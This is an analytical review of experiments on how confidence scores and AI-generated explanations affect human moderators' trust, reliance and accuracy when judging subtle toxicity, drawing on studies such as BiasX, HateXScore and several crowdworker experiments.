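In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40. For each profile, they made a guess and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Half of them saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 that the model was right about similar people. Half of those who saw the score, and half of those who didn't, could see the model's guess before choosing.

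Participants who saw scores switched to the model's answer more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. Without scores, participants switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores therefore improved trust calibration, meaning that people relied on the model more in cases where it was more dependable, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

This is because the profiles that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Participants mostly agreed with the model already when it was confident, so they had little to gain from switching, and their own guesses were no better than the model's when it was unsure. On average, people were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. People did worse at every level of confidence, so someone with only the score to go by would have done best to accept the model's guess every time.

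Half of the participants also knew each person's marital status, which their version of the model did not use. Having this information did not significantly change how often they relied on the model. It probably helped little, since the model was nearly as accurate without it (83% versus 84%).

In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart of how much each attribute had pushed the model's guess up or down. They didn't rely on the model more when it was more confident, and their accuracy didn't improve. With so few people, the experiment could have detected only a large benefit.

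#### Fewer wrong verdicts accepted, more right ones rejected

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) used the same census task with 94 people recruited through the research platform Prolific. Everyone judged 20 profiles and saw a simple statistical model's predictions, and 50 also saw its confidence scores. The researchers chose profiles on which the scores were well calibrated.

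Participants who saw the scores accepted fewer of the model's mistakes, but they gave more wrong answers when the model was right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Ma and colleagues suggest that the scores reminded people that the model could be wrong, so they relied on it less in general.

The effect of such a trade on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If a is the model's accuracy, O the rate of overreliance and U the rate of underreliance, then:

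Final accuracy = 1 − (1 − a) × O − a × U

The model in this experiment was right on 15 of the 20 profiles, so a was 0.75. Each point of added underreliance therefore cancelled out three points of reduced overreliance. Extra doubt does less harm in a moderation queue, where the detector's verdicts are less reliable. If 60% of verdicts are right, one point of added underreliance cancels out only 1.5 points of reduced overreliance. If a third are right, as in the cases that Bachar and colleagues' method passed to people, one point cancels out only half a point. A score that made moderators more sceptical could therefore improve their accuracy, even though it did not do so in the census task.

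Reliance also depended on how well people judged their own accuracy. Before seeing the model's verdict, participants stated how confident they were in their own guess. Those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly had higher rates of both overreliance and underreliance. In a later experiment, the researchers helped people calibrate their confidence before they worked with the model. This improved accuracy and reduced underreliance, but not overreliance.

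People assessed themselves better when they were told after each guess whether they had been right and whether they had been too sure. Asking them why they might be wrong also helped, but participants found this more demanding. A platform could give moderators similar feedback on posts with known answers, although nobody in these experiments was judging toxicity.

#### When the score is miscalibrated

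The detectors in Hu's benchmark were all overconfident. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people work with such scores. They asked 126 Prolific participants whether city photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants practiced on 10 photos, then judged 30 that counted. The "AI" was a fixed list of answers, 70% of them right, and only the scores differed between the three groups of 42.

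| Scores shown | Average score | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| Calibrated | 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| Overconfident | 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

A gap of 10 points between average score and accuracy removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice. People relied more on wrong answers when the scores were overconfident and rejected more right answers when the scores were underconfident. Only 26% of the people shown overconfident scores and 29% of those shown underconfident scores described the scores correctly. Everyone saw a score, so the experiment can't show whether a miscalibrated score is worse than none.

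Li and colleagues tested whether warnings help in a second experiment with another 126 participants. They told each group whether its scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave feedback during practice. About three quarters of the participants with miscalibrated scores now recognised the problem, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Those told that their scores were too high adopted only 46% of the AI's advice, less than the group with calibrated scores. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before.

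A platform with poorly calibrated scores would therefore do better to correct them before showing them to moderators, because a warning beside the score can't make up for poor calibration.

### When to doubt a verdict, and what to look for

A moderator who disagrees with the detector should overrule it only if their own judgement of that post is more likely to be right than the detector's. A calibrated score gives the probability that the detector is right. The probability that the moderator is right depends on what they know and notice, which the score does not improve.

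How much a low confidence score helps therefore depends on whether people and the detector make different mistakes. In the photo experiment, people working alone were right about 65% of the time. The gain of 11.9 points from calibrated scores would bring them to about 77%, better than either people or the AI alone. But the researchers had chosen in advance which of the AI's answers would be wrong, so its mistakes didn't have to be on the photos that people found difficult. In the first census experiment, which used a real model, the AI's mistakes were largely on the cases that people also found difficult.

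Subtle toxicity may be closer to the census task, because vocabulary can mislead hurried moderators just as it can mislead detectors. Suppose the bicycle post scores 0.64. The moderator has good reason to reread it, but if they still don't connect bicycles with theft, they will probably approve it. If the score were 0.95, they might remove the post without understanding it any better. An intent tag on the second sentence gives them something to check, which may be why the tags improved accuracy more than the score did.

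A low confidence score is useful to a moderator who has context the detector lacks. If the detector labels "Lock your bikes, three went missing last week" as toxic, a moderator who has read yesterday's posts about a series of bicycle thefts may recognise it as ordinary advice. A low score gives that moderator a reason to trust their own knowledge over the detector's verdict.

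## How written explanations of toxicity are generated

Unlike an intent tag, a written explanation can spell out the accusation in the bicycle post. The explanations in the BiasX experiment follow a 2019 scheme that pairs each post with the group it targets and the stereotype it implies.

### From post to frame to sentence

Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) argued in *Social Bias Frames* that the harm in a post often lies in what it implies, which a label such as "toxic" leaves out. Their frame is a set of answers about one post, most of them chosen from a fixed list. The targeted group and the implied statement are free text.

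Suppose someone tells a woman to let "one of the boys" carry something and adds, "It's too heavy for you." The frame might look like this:

| Question | Possible answers | Answer for this post |
|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | Yes, maybe, no | Maybe |
| Did the author mean to offend? | Yes, probably, probably not, no | Probably not |
| Is it lewd? | Yes, maybe, no | No |
| Does it target a group? | Yes, no | Yes |
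| Which group? | Free text | Women |
| What does it imply about them? | Free text | Women are physically weak |
| Does the author belong to the group? | Yes, maybe, no | No |

The group and the implied statement come from *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), which uses this post. The other answers are illustrative. To make an explanation, the researchers kept only the two free-text answers: "Targeted group: women. Implies women are physically weak."

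This states the conclusion but leaves the moderator to work out the reasoning. The speaker asks for a boy, not for someone stronger, so the only reason to doubt the woman's strength is her sex. A frame for the bicycle post would likewise give "immigrants" and "are thieves" but leave out that only the family's origin prompts the warning.

Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers in the US and Canada fill in frames for 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, with three workers per post. Pairs of workers agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time, and 82% of the workers were White, so a frame records how particular readers understood a post.

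The researchers then trained two early language models, GPT and GPT-2, to fill in frames. The models were fairly good at recognising offensive posts but often generated a generic stereotype about the group instead of what the post implied. One tweet mocked the election that Hamas won in Gaza as "one man, one vote, one time". The annotators wrote that it portrayed Muslims as authoritarian, while the model generated "muslims are terrorists". The models did better when the stereotype shared words with the post, which is rare when the toxicity is subtle.

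### Prompting a model with a few examples

By 2023, researchers could get such explanations without training a model. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a prompt with six completed examples, three toxic and three harmless, followed by a new post. The model continued the pattern, shown here with two posts from the paper:

| Line | Toxic post | Harmless post |
|---|---|---|
| Post | "It's too heavy for you." | "This is fucking annoying because it keeps raining in my country" |
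| Offensive | Yes | No |
| Targeted group | Women | N/A |
| Explanation | Implies women are physically weak | Uses profanity without prejudice or hate |

The original frame has no implied statement for a harmless post, so the researchers added a different kind of explanation. It consists of an acknowledgment of what might alarm a moderator, such as a swear word, followed by a denial that the post is hateful. This denial is harder to check than the explanation for the toxic post, because the moderator would have to rule out every demeaning implication instead of considering whether one particular implication is there. The same sentence also fits almost any harmless post with a swear word, so it is little better than a generic explanation.

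The order of the lines matters because a language model chooses each word in light of the words before it. If v is the verdict, g the group and e the explanation, the probability of a completed frame is:

P(v, g, e | post) = P(v | post) × P(g | post, v) × P(e | post, v, g)

The researchers took the most probable verdict but allowed slight variation in the group and the explanation. If "offensive" has a probability of 0.64 for the bicycle post, the model outputs "yes" and then an explanation of why the post is offensive. That explanation may sound as certain as it would at 0.99. If the probability were 0.48, the model would output "no" and an explanation of why the post is harmless. Participants did not see the verdict line, but they could usually infer the verdict from the explanation.

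### Four requests and who sets the verdict

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tried three other requests on 100 tweets, with four worked examples in each prompt.

| Request | Wording | Who sets the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the frame | Completed frames, then a new post | The model, before it explains |
| Explain why | "Please explain why this tweet is hateful" (or "non-hateful") | Whoever writes the prompt |
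| Reason step by step | The same question, with an answer that starts "Let's think step-by-step." | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Give the context | "What is the context of the tweet?" | Nobody |

In a moderation tool, the word "hateful" in the second and third requests would normally come from the detector's verdict. If the detector flagged a harmless post, the model would write an argument for removing it, because it was prompted to do only that.

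A model usually uses step-by-step reasoning to work towards an answer. Here, the question already contains the answer, so the model only has to produce steps that lead to it. To leave the verdict open, a prompt has to ask whether the tweet is hateful and request the reasoning before the verdict.

GPT-3 produced explanations for opposite verdicts on a tweet whose author told critics to "ban the nazis" before worrying about the author's own posts. When asked why the tweet was hateful, GPT-3 wrote that the tweet played down Nazi ideology, and when asked why it was not hateful, the model wrote that the author was only suggesting what to deal with first.

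Asking for context avoids this problem, but for the same tweet GPT-3 described a recent controversy over Twitter's bans that the tweet does not mention. Wang and colleagues found that many other answers to this request only summarised the tweet. Crowdworkers rated asking for context the least useful of the three requests for producing good explanations.

### Correct, persuasive and faithful explanations

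An explanation is correct if its claims about the post are true, and persuasive if readers find it convincing. It is faithful if it reflects what led the detector to classify the post as it did.

An explanation can be correct about a post but unfaithful to the detector's reasons for flagging it, or faithful but incorrect. Suppose a detector flags the bicycle post and the screen shows "This post implies that immigrants are thieves." The explanation is correct, but if the detector would also have flagged "A family from over the border has moved into number 12. Bring them a cake", it was probably reacting to the mention of foreigners, and the explanation is unfaithful. Suppose instead that a detector flags "Lock your bikes, three went missing last week" because it associates bicycle theft with newcomers. An explanation that reveals this association is faithful but wrong about the post. It could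 still help a moderator see the detector's mistake.

A language model can write fluently in support of either verdict, so a persuasive explanation may still be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated the persuasiveness of explanations for the 50 tweets whose majority label was "not hateful". Explanations of why a tweet was hateful averaged 3.37 out of 5, while explanations of why it was not hateful, which agreed with the majority label, averaged 3.03. The labels are open to dispute, since some of these tweets contained slurs and one of the three original annotators had chosen "hateful" for half of them.

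Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the ratings of "non-hateful" explanations, and raised them more when that verdict was wrong. Averaged over fluency, informativeness, persuasiveness and soundness, the gain was 0.54 points on tweets labelled hateful and 0.30 on tweets labelled not hateful.

A reader cannot tell from the wording whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the verdict was reached. If a classifier flags a post and a separate language model writes the explanation, the language model has no access to what led the classifier to flag it. Even when one model does both, the explanation may have little to do with the verdict. *SMARTER* (2025) gives an example in which a Llama model wrote that a post demeaned gay people and met the definition of hate speech, then labelled it "Normal".

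#### Testing faithfulness by hiding words

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, tested whether the words that an explanation quotes affect the verdict. Their method hides the quoted words and has the model estimate again how likely the post is to be hateful. For a hateful verdict, the score is the size of the change:

Quotation score = |p(original post) − p(post with quoted words hidden)|

If hiding "Count your bicycles tonight" lowered the bicycle post from 0.64 to 0.20, the explanation would score 0.44. When the verdict is that a post is harmless, the score is 1 minus the change, since hiding the quoted words should make little difference. Explanations that quote nothing, or the whole post, get zero.

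The researchers tested GPT-4o (2024) and six smaller models that anyone can download. The table shows results for four of them on HateCheck, where most of the hate is explicit, and Latent Hatred, where much of it is implied.

| Model | HateCheck: verdicts right | HateCheck: quotation score | Latent Hatred: verdicts right | Latent Hatred: quotation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 0.81 | 72% | 0.68 |
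| LLaMA-8B | 93% | 0.75 | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen-7B | 83% | 0.63 | 59% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.22 |

Mistral was slightly more accurate than Qwen on HateCheck, but its quotation score was far lower. A detector can therefore be fairly accurate even when its explanations quote words that have little bearing on its verdicts.

The test measures only part of faithfulness. An explanation might quote the decisive words but give the wrong reason why they matter. It might also quote one of two phrases that are each enough for a hateful verdict, so hiding that phrase changes little. Implied toxicity often depends on the whole post. For example, the bicycle post without its second sentence only reports news about a neighbour.

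Hu and Lee also had three experts judge 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. When the model's verdict contradicted the dataset's label, the experts agreed with the model 75% of the time if the explanation had a high overall score, and 23% of the time if it had a low one. Hu and Lee take this as a sign that good explanations can help identify wrong labels. But the experts had read the explanations before judging the posts, so the explanations may have persuaded some of them even when the labels were right.

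### How often the explanations are right

BiasX gives the most direct figures, but they are from 2023 and come from only 30 posts, 10 of each type:

| Posts | GPT-3.5 explanations right |
|---|---|
| Hard-toxic | 60% |
| Hard-non-toxic | 90% |
| Easy | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues report in a footnote that GPT-4 explained 80% of the hard-toxic posts correctly, which is two more out of ten than GPT-3.5. If the posts were a random sample, the 95% intervals would be about 31% to 83% for GPT-3.5 and 49% to 94% for GPT-4, so the improvement could easily be chance. The sample was not random, however, because the researchers picked the hard posts from those that another classifier had got wrong.

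The paper calls its measure "binary accuracy", which suggests that an explanation counted as right if it correctly classed the post as toxic or harmless. An explanation that named the wrong stereotype could therefore have counted as correct. One of GPT-3.5's errors was on the joke "Alabama where eharmony and ancestry are the same website". Eharmony is a dating site and Ancestry traces family trees, so the joke implies that people in Alabama marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 gave "N/A" as the target and described a joke about two unrelated websites.

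*HateMirage* (2026) used GPT-4 to write separate explanations of a post's target, intent and implication. Two annotators rated the explanations for 100 posts and gave the lowest ratings to those about implications, possibly because naming a group is easier than working out what a post suggests about it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the ratings are weak evidence about current models.

Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, tested a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7 from early 2025. Their system combines a language model with a dictionary of derogatory terms and explains only the posts it flags. The test set had 1,600 tweets in English, French and Greek. Eighteen volunteers from organisations concerned with hate speech, digital rights and online safety rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude's English explanations scored 4.24 for content (relevance, completeness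 and correctness) and 4.66 for fluency. In Greek, where the system raised more false alarms, the scores were 3.35 and 4.12.

Raters gave explanations of wrong verdicts lower marks for content, but these explanations usually still read well. They also tended to include irrelevant details that seemed to support the verdict. Raters sometimes complained that explanations exaggerated how toxic a tweet was. Liartis and colleagues do not report separate scores for implied hate, and an average of 4.24 doesn't show what share of explanations were correct.

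*PEACE 2.0* (2026) separates open from implied hate, with 50 examples of each in its human evaluation of explanations. Raters scored fluency, informativeness, persuasiveness, soundness and specificity, but did not score correctness separately. No known test measures how often a 2026 model explains implied toxicity correctly, so there is no current figure to compare with the 60% and 80% from BiasX.

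### Models that apply a written policy

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models Bluesky's policy of about 3,000 words and had them judge 1,000 randomly chosen posts, many with images. The researchers marked 27 of the posts as unsafe in their own annotations, which served as the answer key.

| Model | Unsafe posts found | Flags that were right |
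|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% |

If an explanation can be correct only when the flag it explains is correct, then at most 55% of Gemini's explanations and 31% of GPT-5.6's were correct on these posts. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which broke the rules, 88% of Gemini's flags and 87% of GPT-5.6's were correct. Much of the policy concerns sexual or graphic content, so these figures do not measure how well the models understand implied hate.

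After the models gave their verdicts on the labelled posts, Majumdar and colleagues asked them for a short justification and supporting passages from the policy. Models that agreed on a verdict tended to cite the same rules, while those that disagreed cited different ones. On some posts, Gemma 4 cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 cited an exception to it. A moderator who saw only one of these justifications would see that it cited a real rule, but not that another model had used a different rule to reach the opposite verdict. The researchers did not check whether the justifications were correct.

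These models wrote their justifications after the verdict, so the justifications could not have influenced it. Other models can write their reasoning first, but this does not always improve the verdicts. According to *GMP* (2026), GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.1 were generally worse at applying written moderation rules when their "thinking mode" was on. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), turning reasoning on raised a model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.72 to 0.83 under a custom policy for games but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for film.

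*LPG* (2026) suggests that this may happen because models that reason freely tend to process the policy superficially and rely on ideas of safety from their training. It proposes a fixed sequence of steps that starts with the intent behind the content. Without these steps, a model could produce a plausible explanation based on the wrong rules when a platform's rules differ from what the model learned in training.

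Writing reasons for every post also takes time. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model that can skip the reasoning, write it for every policy it checks, or write it only when it predicts that a case is difficult. The last setting saves time but depends on the model predicting difficulty correctly. A remark such as "It's too heavy for you" contains no obvious warning sign, so the model might classify it as easy and give a verdict without an explanation.

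## Whether written explanations help people recognise subtle toxicity

The main test of written explanations like "Implies women are physically weak" is the BiasX experiment. Zhang and colleagues showed one group posts with explanations by GPT-3.5, another group posts with explanations by experts, and a third group only the posts. The experts' explanations improved decisions on subtle posts, while GPT-3.5's did not change overall accuracy.

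### How the experiment worked

BiasX draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, intuitive judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning. Zhang and colleagues hoped that an explanation would make people think about what a post implies instead of reacting to its vocabulary. Park et al. (2025) later found some evidence that people do react to vocabulary. In *HateBuffer*, they tested a tool that alters hateful text to protect moderators' well-being. Participants who could see the original offensive wording often decided by checking for explicit expressions.

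The BiasX participants were US crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with at least 5,000 approved tasks. After four rounds of practice, they had to label two straightforward posts correctly without help. Of 731 people who tried, 603 passed and 490 went on to the main task. The researchers dropped those who failed check questions, which left 454.

Everyone judged the same 30 posts and chose one of four actions for each:

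| Action | Kind of post | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Neither offensive nor prejudiced | Anyone can see it |
| Lenient | Angry or profane, but not prejudiced | Users can choose to hide such posts |
| Moderate | Offensive or stereotyping, without a call for violence or hate | Users see a warning first |
| Block | Hate speech, or encouragement of violence against minorities | Nobody can see it |

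Ten posts were hard-toxic, ten were hard-non-toxic and ten were easy. "You mean your boyfriend coded it up in a week!" is hard-toxic because it implies that a woman could not have written the program. The hard-non-toxic posts include a profanity-filled rant about a rainy autumn. Half of the easy posts contain slurs or open hatred, and the other half are bland, such as a message thanking people for a retweet.

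The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The first showed only the post. The second also named the group that the post targets, such as "women", or showed "N/A" if there was none. The third showed GPT-3.5's full explanation, which gives the target group followed by a sentence. The fourth showed explanations in the same format by "experts", who were two of the paper's authors.

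### Better decisions with expert explanations only

An answer counted as correct only if the participant chose the right one of the four actions.

| Display | All posts | Hard-toxic | Hard-non-toxic | Easy | Median seconds per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 10.6 |
| Target group | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 15.0 |
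| Expert explanation | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 14.9 |

GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy on hard-toxic posts by 2.4 points but lowered it by 2.1 points on hard-non-toxic posts and by 0.3 on easy ones. Over 1,000 judgements of each kind, that would mean 24 more correct answers on hard-toxic posts and 24 fewer on the other two kinds combined. The paper's abstract mentions the gain but not the losses.

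None of these small changes is reliable. If the groups were about equal in size, each made roughly 1,100 judgements on hard-toxic posts, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of at least 4 points either way. The data are therefore compatible with either a modest benefit or modest harm from GPT-3.5's explanations.

Expert explanations produced larger gains, of 7.2 points on hard-toxic posts and 7.7 on hard-non-toxic ones. They made no clear difference on easy posts, where there was little room for improvement.

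All three kinds of help added 4 to 5 seconds per post. Some participants saw only a label for the target group, which takes a moment to read, so Zhang and colleagues attribute their added time to extra thinking. But these participants were no more accurate overall than people without help, and on easy posts their accuracy was 3.9 percentage points lower. 56% of them agreed that the work was mentally demanding, compared with 41% in each of the groups with full explanations. A label such as "women" or "N/A" may have left them wondering what it was supposed to tell them. Longer decision times are therefore weak evidence of the careful reasoning that BiasX was meant to encourage.

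### Noticing toxicity and choosing the right action

Accuracy over four actions depends on both recognising whether a post is toxic and judging how severe it is. Someone who notices the insult in the boyfriend remark but responds too harshly by blocking it gets the same score as someone who misses the insult altogether.

Zhang and colleagues also report a binary score for the groups with full explanations. It counts Moderate and Block as "toxic", and Allow and Lenient as "harmless".

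| Posts | Right with GPT-3.5's explanations | Right with expert explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-toxic | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Hard-non-toxic | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All | 77.4% | 80.4% |

When participants saw a correct explanation, for example that a post implied women are physically weak, they still chose Allow or Lenient in 36% of their judgements on hard-toxic posts. Either they did not accept the explanation, or they accepted it but did not think the post broke the rules.

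On hard-non-toxic posts, the expert explanations were 9.8 points ahead of GPT-3.5's on the four-way score but only 2.4 points ahead on the two-way score, so most of their advantage came from helping people choose between Allow and Lenient. That choice has little effect on how much speech is wrongly blocked, because the post stays up either way.

The paper gives no two-way score for people who saw only the post, so the published averages don't show how much the expert explanations improved recognition itself. Some of the 7.2-point gain on hard-toxic posts may have come from people who had already noticed the toxicity and now chose the right severity.

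The verdicts implied by GPT-3.5's explanations were correct on 25 of the 30 posts (83.3%). A person who always followed them would have been more accurate than the average participant in either group. People with expert explanations were more accurate than the model only on hard-toxic posts (64.1% versus 60%).

### Two posts, four displays

Zhang and colleagues describe two of the hard-toxic posts in detail. One of them claims that under the makeup and clothes, "biologically he's still a man". The other is the joke about Alabama, eharmony and Ancestry. These are the shares of participants who judged each post correctly:

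| Display | Post about a transgender person | Alabama joke |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 39.7% | 55.4% |
| Target group | 54.5% | 52.7% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Expert explanation | 58.1% | 60.0% |

For the post about a transgender person, GPT-3.5's explanation and the experts' were much the same: the post targets transgender people and denies that their gender is real. Each explanation raised accuracy by about 20 points, but the name of the target group alone raised it by 14.8 points. The post never mentions transgender people and uses the pronoun "he", so a hurried reader may not realise whom it is about. Readers who are told the group can easily infer the rest.

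Accuracy was 15.6 points lower when participants saw GPT-3.5's explanation that the Alabama joke was about two unrelated websites than when they had no help. The explanation seems to have led many of them to stop looking for another meaning. If it had made them think harder, they might have asked what would be funny about two unrelated websites.

According to the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, the group that saw only the target also got its labels from GPT-3.5, so for this joke they probably saw "N/A". They did almost as well as people with no help. The misleading sentence apparently hurt performance more than the misleading label, although with about 113 people per group, a difference of this size on one post could just about be due to chance.

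The expert explanation, "Implies that people from Alabama marry their family", raised accuracy by only 4.6 points. Four in ten participants still got the post wrong. Many of them may have understood the joke. The rule covers generalisations about "minority demographic groups", and a participant could reasonably doubt that people from Alabama count as one.

The researchers chose both posts as illustrations, so their effects are probably larger than usual. In a set of ten posts, a gain of 20.5 points on one post adds about 2 points to the average. If the researchers scored single posts the same way as the averages, the post about a transgender person accounts for most of the 2.4-point gain from GPT-3.5's explanations.

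### Did the reason help, or the verdict?

Participants could usually infer the verdict from an explanation, so the expert explanations may have improved accuracy either by helping people understand the posts better or by giving away the right answer, which some of them then followed.

To separate these effects, an experiment needs a group that sees only the verdict. BiasX had no such group. The target-group display comes closest, since a named group suggests that the post is toxic and "N/A" suggests that it is harmless. Here are the scores on hard-toxic posts, arranged by who supplied the help:

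| Source | Target group only | Target group and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| Experts | Not tested | 51.3% |

Adding GPT-3.5's sentence to the target group it named made a difference of only 0.6 points. Replacing GPT-3.5's explanations with the experts' made a difference of 4.8 points, but the experts both wrote better reasons and implied the right verdict on all ten posts, compared with six for GPT-3.5. The study had no participants who saw the experts' target groups without the sentences, which would have shown how much the reasons contributed.

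#### What a bare verdict does

An earlier experiment on toxicity did include a verdict without an explanation. For *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) recruited crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk in August 2018. Each worker read 48 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and predicted what share of readers would find each one toxic, choosing from four ranges: under 25%, 25 to 50%, 50 to 75%, or over 75%. To obtain the correct answers, the researchers had first asked 54 other crowdworkers for their own opinion of each comment.

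Some participants saw the detector's prediction, some saw words and phrases it had highlighted as toxic, and some saw both. Each group had 80 people. The detector was a recurrent neural network, an older type of language-processing model.

| Display | Right | Agreed with the detector | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
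| Verdict | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% |
| Verdict and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% |

Seeing the detector's verdict raised people's agreement with it by about 10 points, although the verdict came with no reason and the instructions warned that the detector was "not entirely reliable". People did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not improve, because the detector was right on only 37.5% of the comments. The researchers had deliberately chosen many that it misjudged.

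Highlights without a verdict did not change agreement, but participants missed more toxic comments (35.3% instead of 27.6%) and wrongly labelled fewer comments as toxic. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxicity elsewhere in the comment. This would be a particular problem for subtle toxicity, where there may be no toxic word to highlight.

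When the model is reliable, its verdict alone can improve people's accuracy. In the deception-detection task of *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), the model was right 87% of the time, and people who saw its verdicts were significantly more accurate than people who saw only explanations.

The expert explanations in BiasX always implied the right verdict. Crowdworkers moved 10 points towards a detector even though they had been warned about it, so a plain "toxic" or "harmless" from the experts might have produced much of the 7.2-point gain on hard-toxic posts. The two tasks differ too much to estimate the share. BiasX is therefore good evidence that correct help improves decisions, but it can't show that the help has to include an explanation.

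When explanations might be wrong, it matters a great deal to a platform why they help people decide better. A moderator who has understood the reason given can check it against the post, but one who is following a verdict has no way of noticing the error. If the explanations are correct, the difference may not matter to the platform.

### The researchers' answers and the participants' views

The BiasX researchers wrote the moderation rules, chose the hard posts and wrote the expert explanations. "Accuracy" in the study therefore means agreement with the researchers, and participants who read the expert explanations were reading what the researchers thought.

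Some of the answers are debatable. The joke "What's Jesus's favorite gun? A nail gun" counts as harmless, but the instructions list "offensive or dark jokes" among the examples for Moderate. A participant who followed that instruction and rated this joke about the crucifixion Moderate would be marked wrong. An expert explanation would show the same participant which rating the researchers favoured, so their score could rise without them getting any better at recognising toxicity.

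Participants also had a reason to give the expected answer. In the instructions included in their preprint, Zhang and colleagues warned participants that their work might be rejected if their labels consistently disagreed with those of other annotators. Mechanical Turk workers usually aren't paid for rejected work. Professional moderators' work is also checked, but against a detailed policy they have been trained to apply.

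Political orientation made a larger difference than the explanations did. Across all displays, strongly liberal participants were right on 53.5% of hard-toxic posts and strongly conservative participants on 39.5%, a gap of 14 points, or about twice the gain from expert explanations. On easy posts the figures were 87.7% and 74.3%, so the groups differed in more than how well they noticed hidden meanings.

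An explanation can tell people what a post implies, but they may not consider the implication prejudiced. Someone who believes that a trans woman is a man will learn little from being told that a post implies this. This may be one reason why 42% of participants misjudged the post about a transgender person even with the expert explanation. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether explanations could narrow the political gap. A rule stating whether such claims are allowed would be more likely to narrow it, because moderators could apply the rule whatever they think of the claim.

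### From thirty posts to a review queue

The large number of participants makes the results fairly precise for these 30 posts, but the ten hard-toxic posts are too few to represent the many ways people imply contempt. They were also all in English, and the rules were written from a US perspective.

The hard posts also differ from those in a normal moderation queue because the researchers chose them from the mistakes of a classifier called DeBERTa. This means DeBERTa had classified every hard-toxic post as harmless. A platform that used DeBERTa as its detector would not have flagged these posts, and moderators would have seen them only if users reported them.

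The same applies when one model both flags posts and explains them. If GPT-3.5 had been the detector, it would have let the Alabama joke through. A moderator would have seen its explanation about "two unrelated websites" only after a user had complained about the joke, and the complaint would have been a hint that something was wrong. Participants in BiasX had no such hint. On the other hand, a moderator reviewing a queue of flagged posts would mostly see explanations of why a post is toxic, including many for harmless posts the detector had misread.

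Trained moderators might also respond differently, because people who know the rules well have less to gain from being told what a post implies. Calabrese and colleagues considered Snapchat's professional moderators highly accurate already, so they did not expect explanations to improve accuracy.

Experts may also be influenced by a model's explanations. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia et al. (2023) had people label social media posts as sponsored or not, with or without explanations written by ChatGPT. Agreement between the majority label and the model was higher with explanations: 88.5% versus 81% among non-experts, and 92% versus 77.5% among legal experts. The researchers could not measure accuracy, partly because the legal experts who worked without explanations often disagreed with one another. The higher agreement could therefore mean that the explanations corrected mistakes or persuaded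 experts to give up sound judgements. The task is also quite different from recognising implied hate.

### Why feeling helped is weak evidence

In BiasX, 77.1% of participants who saw GPT-3.5's explanations agreed that these made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, as did 78.1% of those who saw expert explanations. The two groups felt almost equally helped, although GPT-3.5 had misread four of the ten hard-toxic posts and its explanations brought no overall gain in accuracy.

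One interpretation is that people become more aware of stereotypes without becoming better at choosing an action. Another is that a well-phrased explanation feels informative whether or not it is right. A participant who accepted GPT-3.5's explanation of the Alabama joke would have no reason to feel misled, because BiasX did not tell participants which of their answers were wrong.

A study of a different kind of labelling also found a larger effect on confidence than on understanding. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 Prolific crowdworkers to identify themes such as vaccine hesitancy in excerpts from community conversations. Each person labelled about 20 excerpts, and some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, without reasons.

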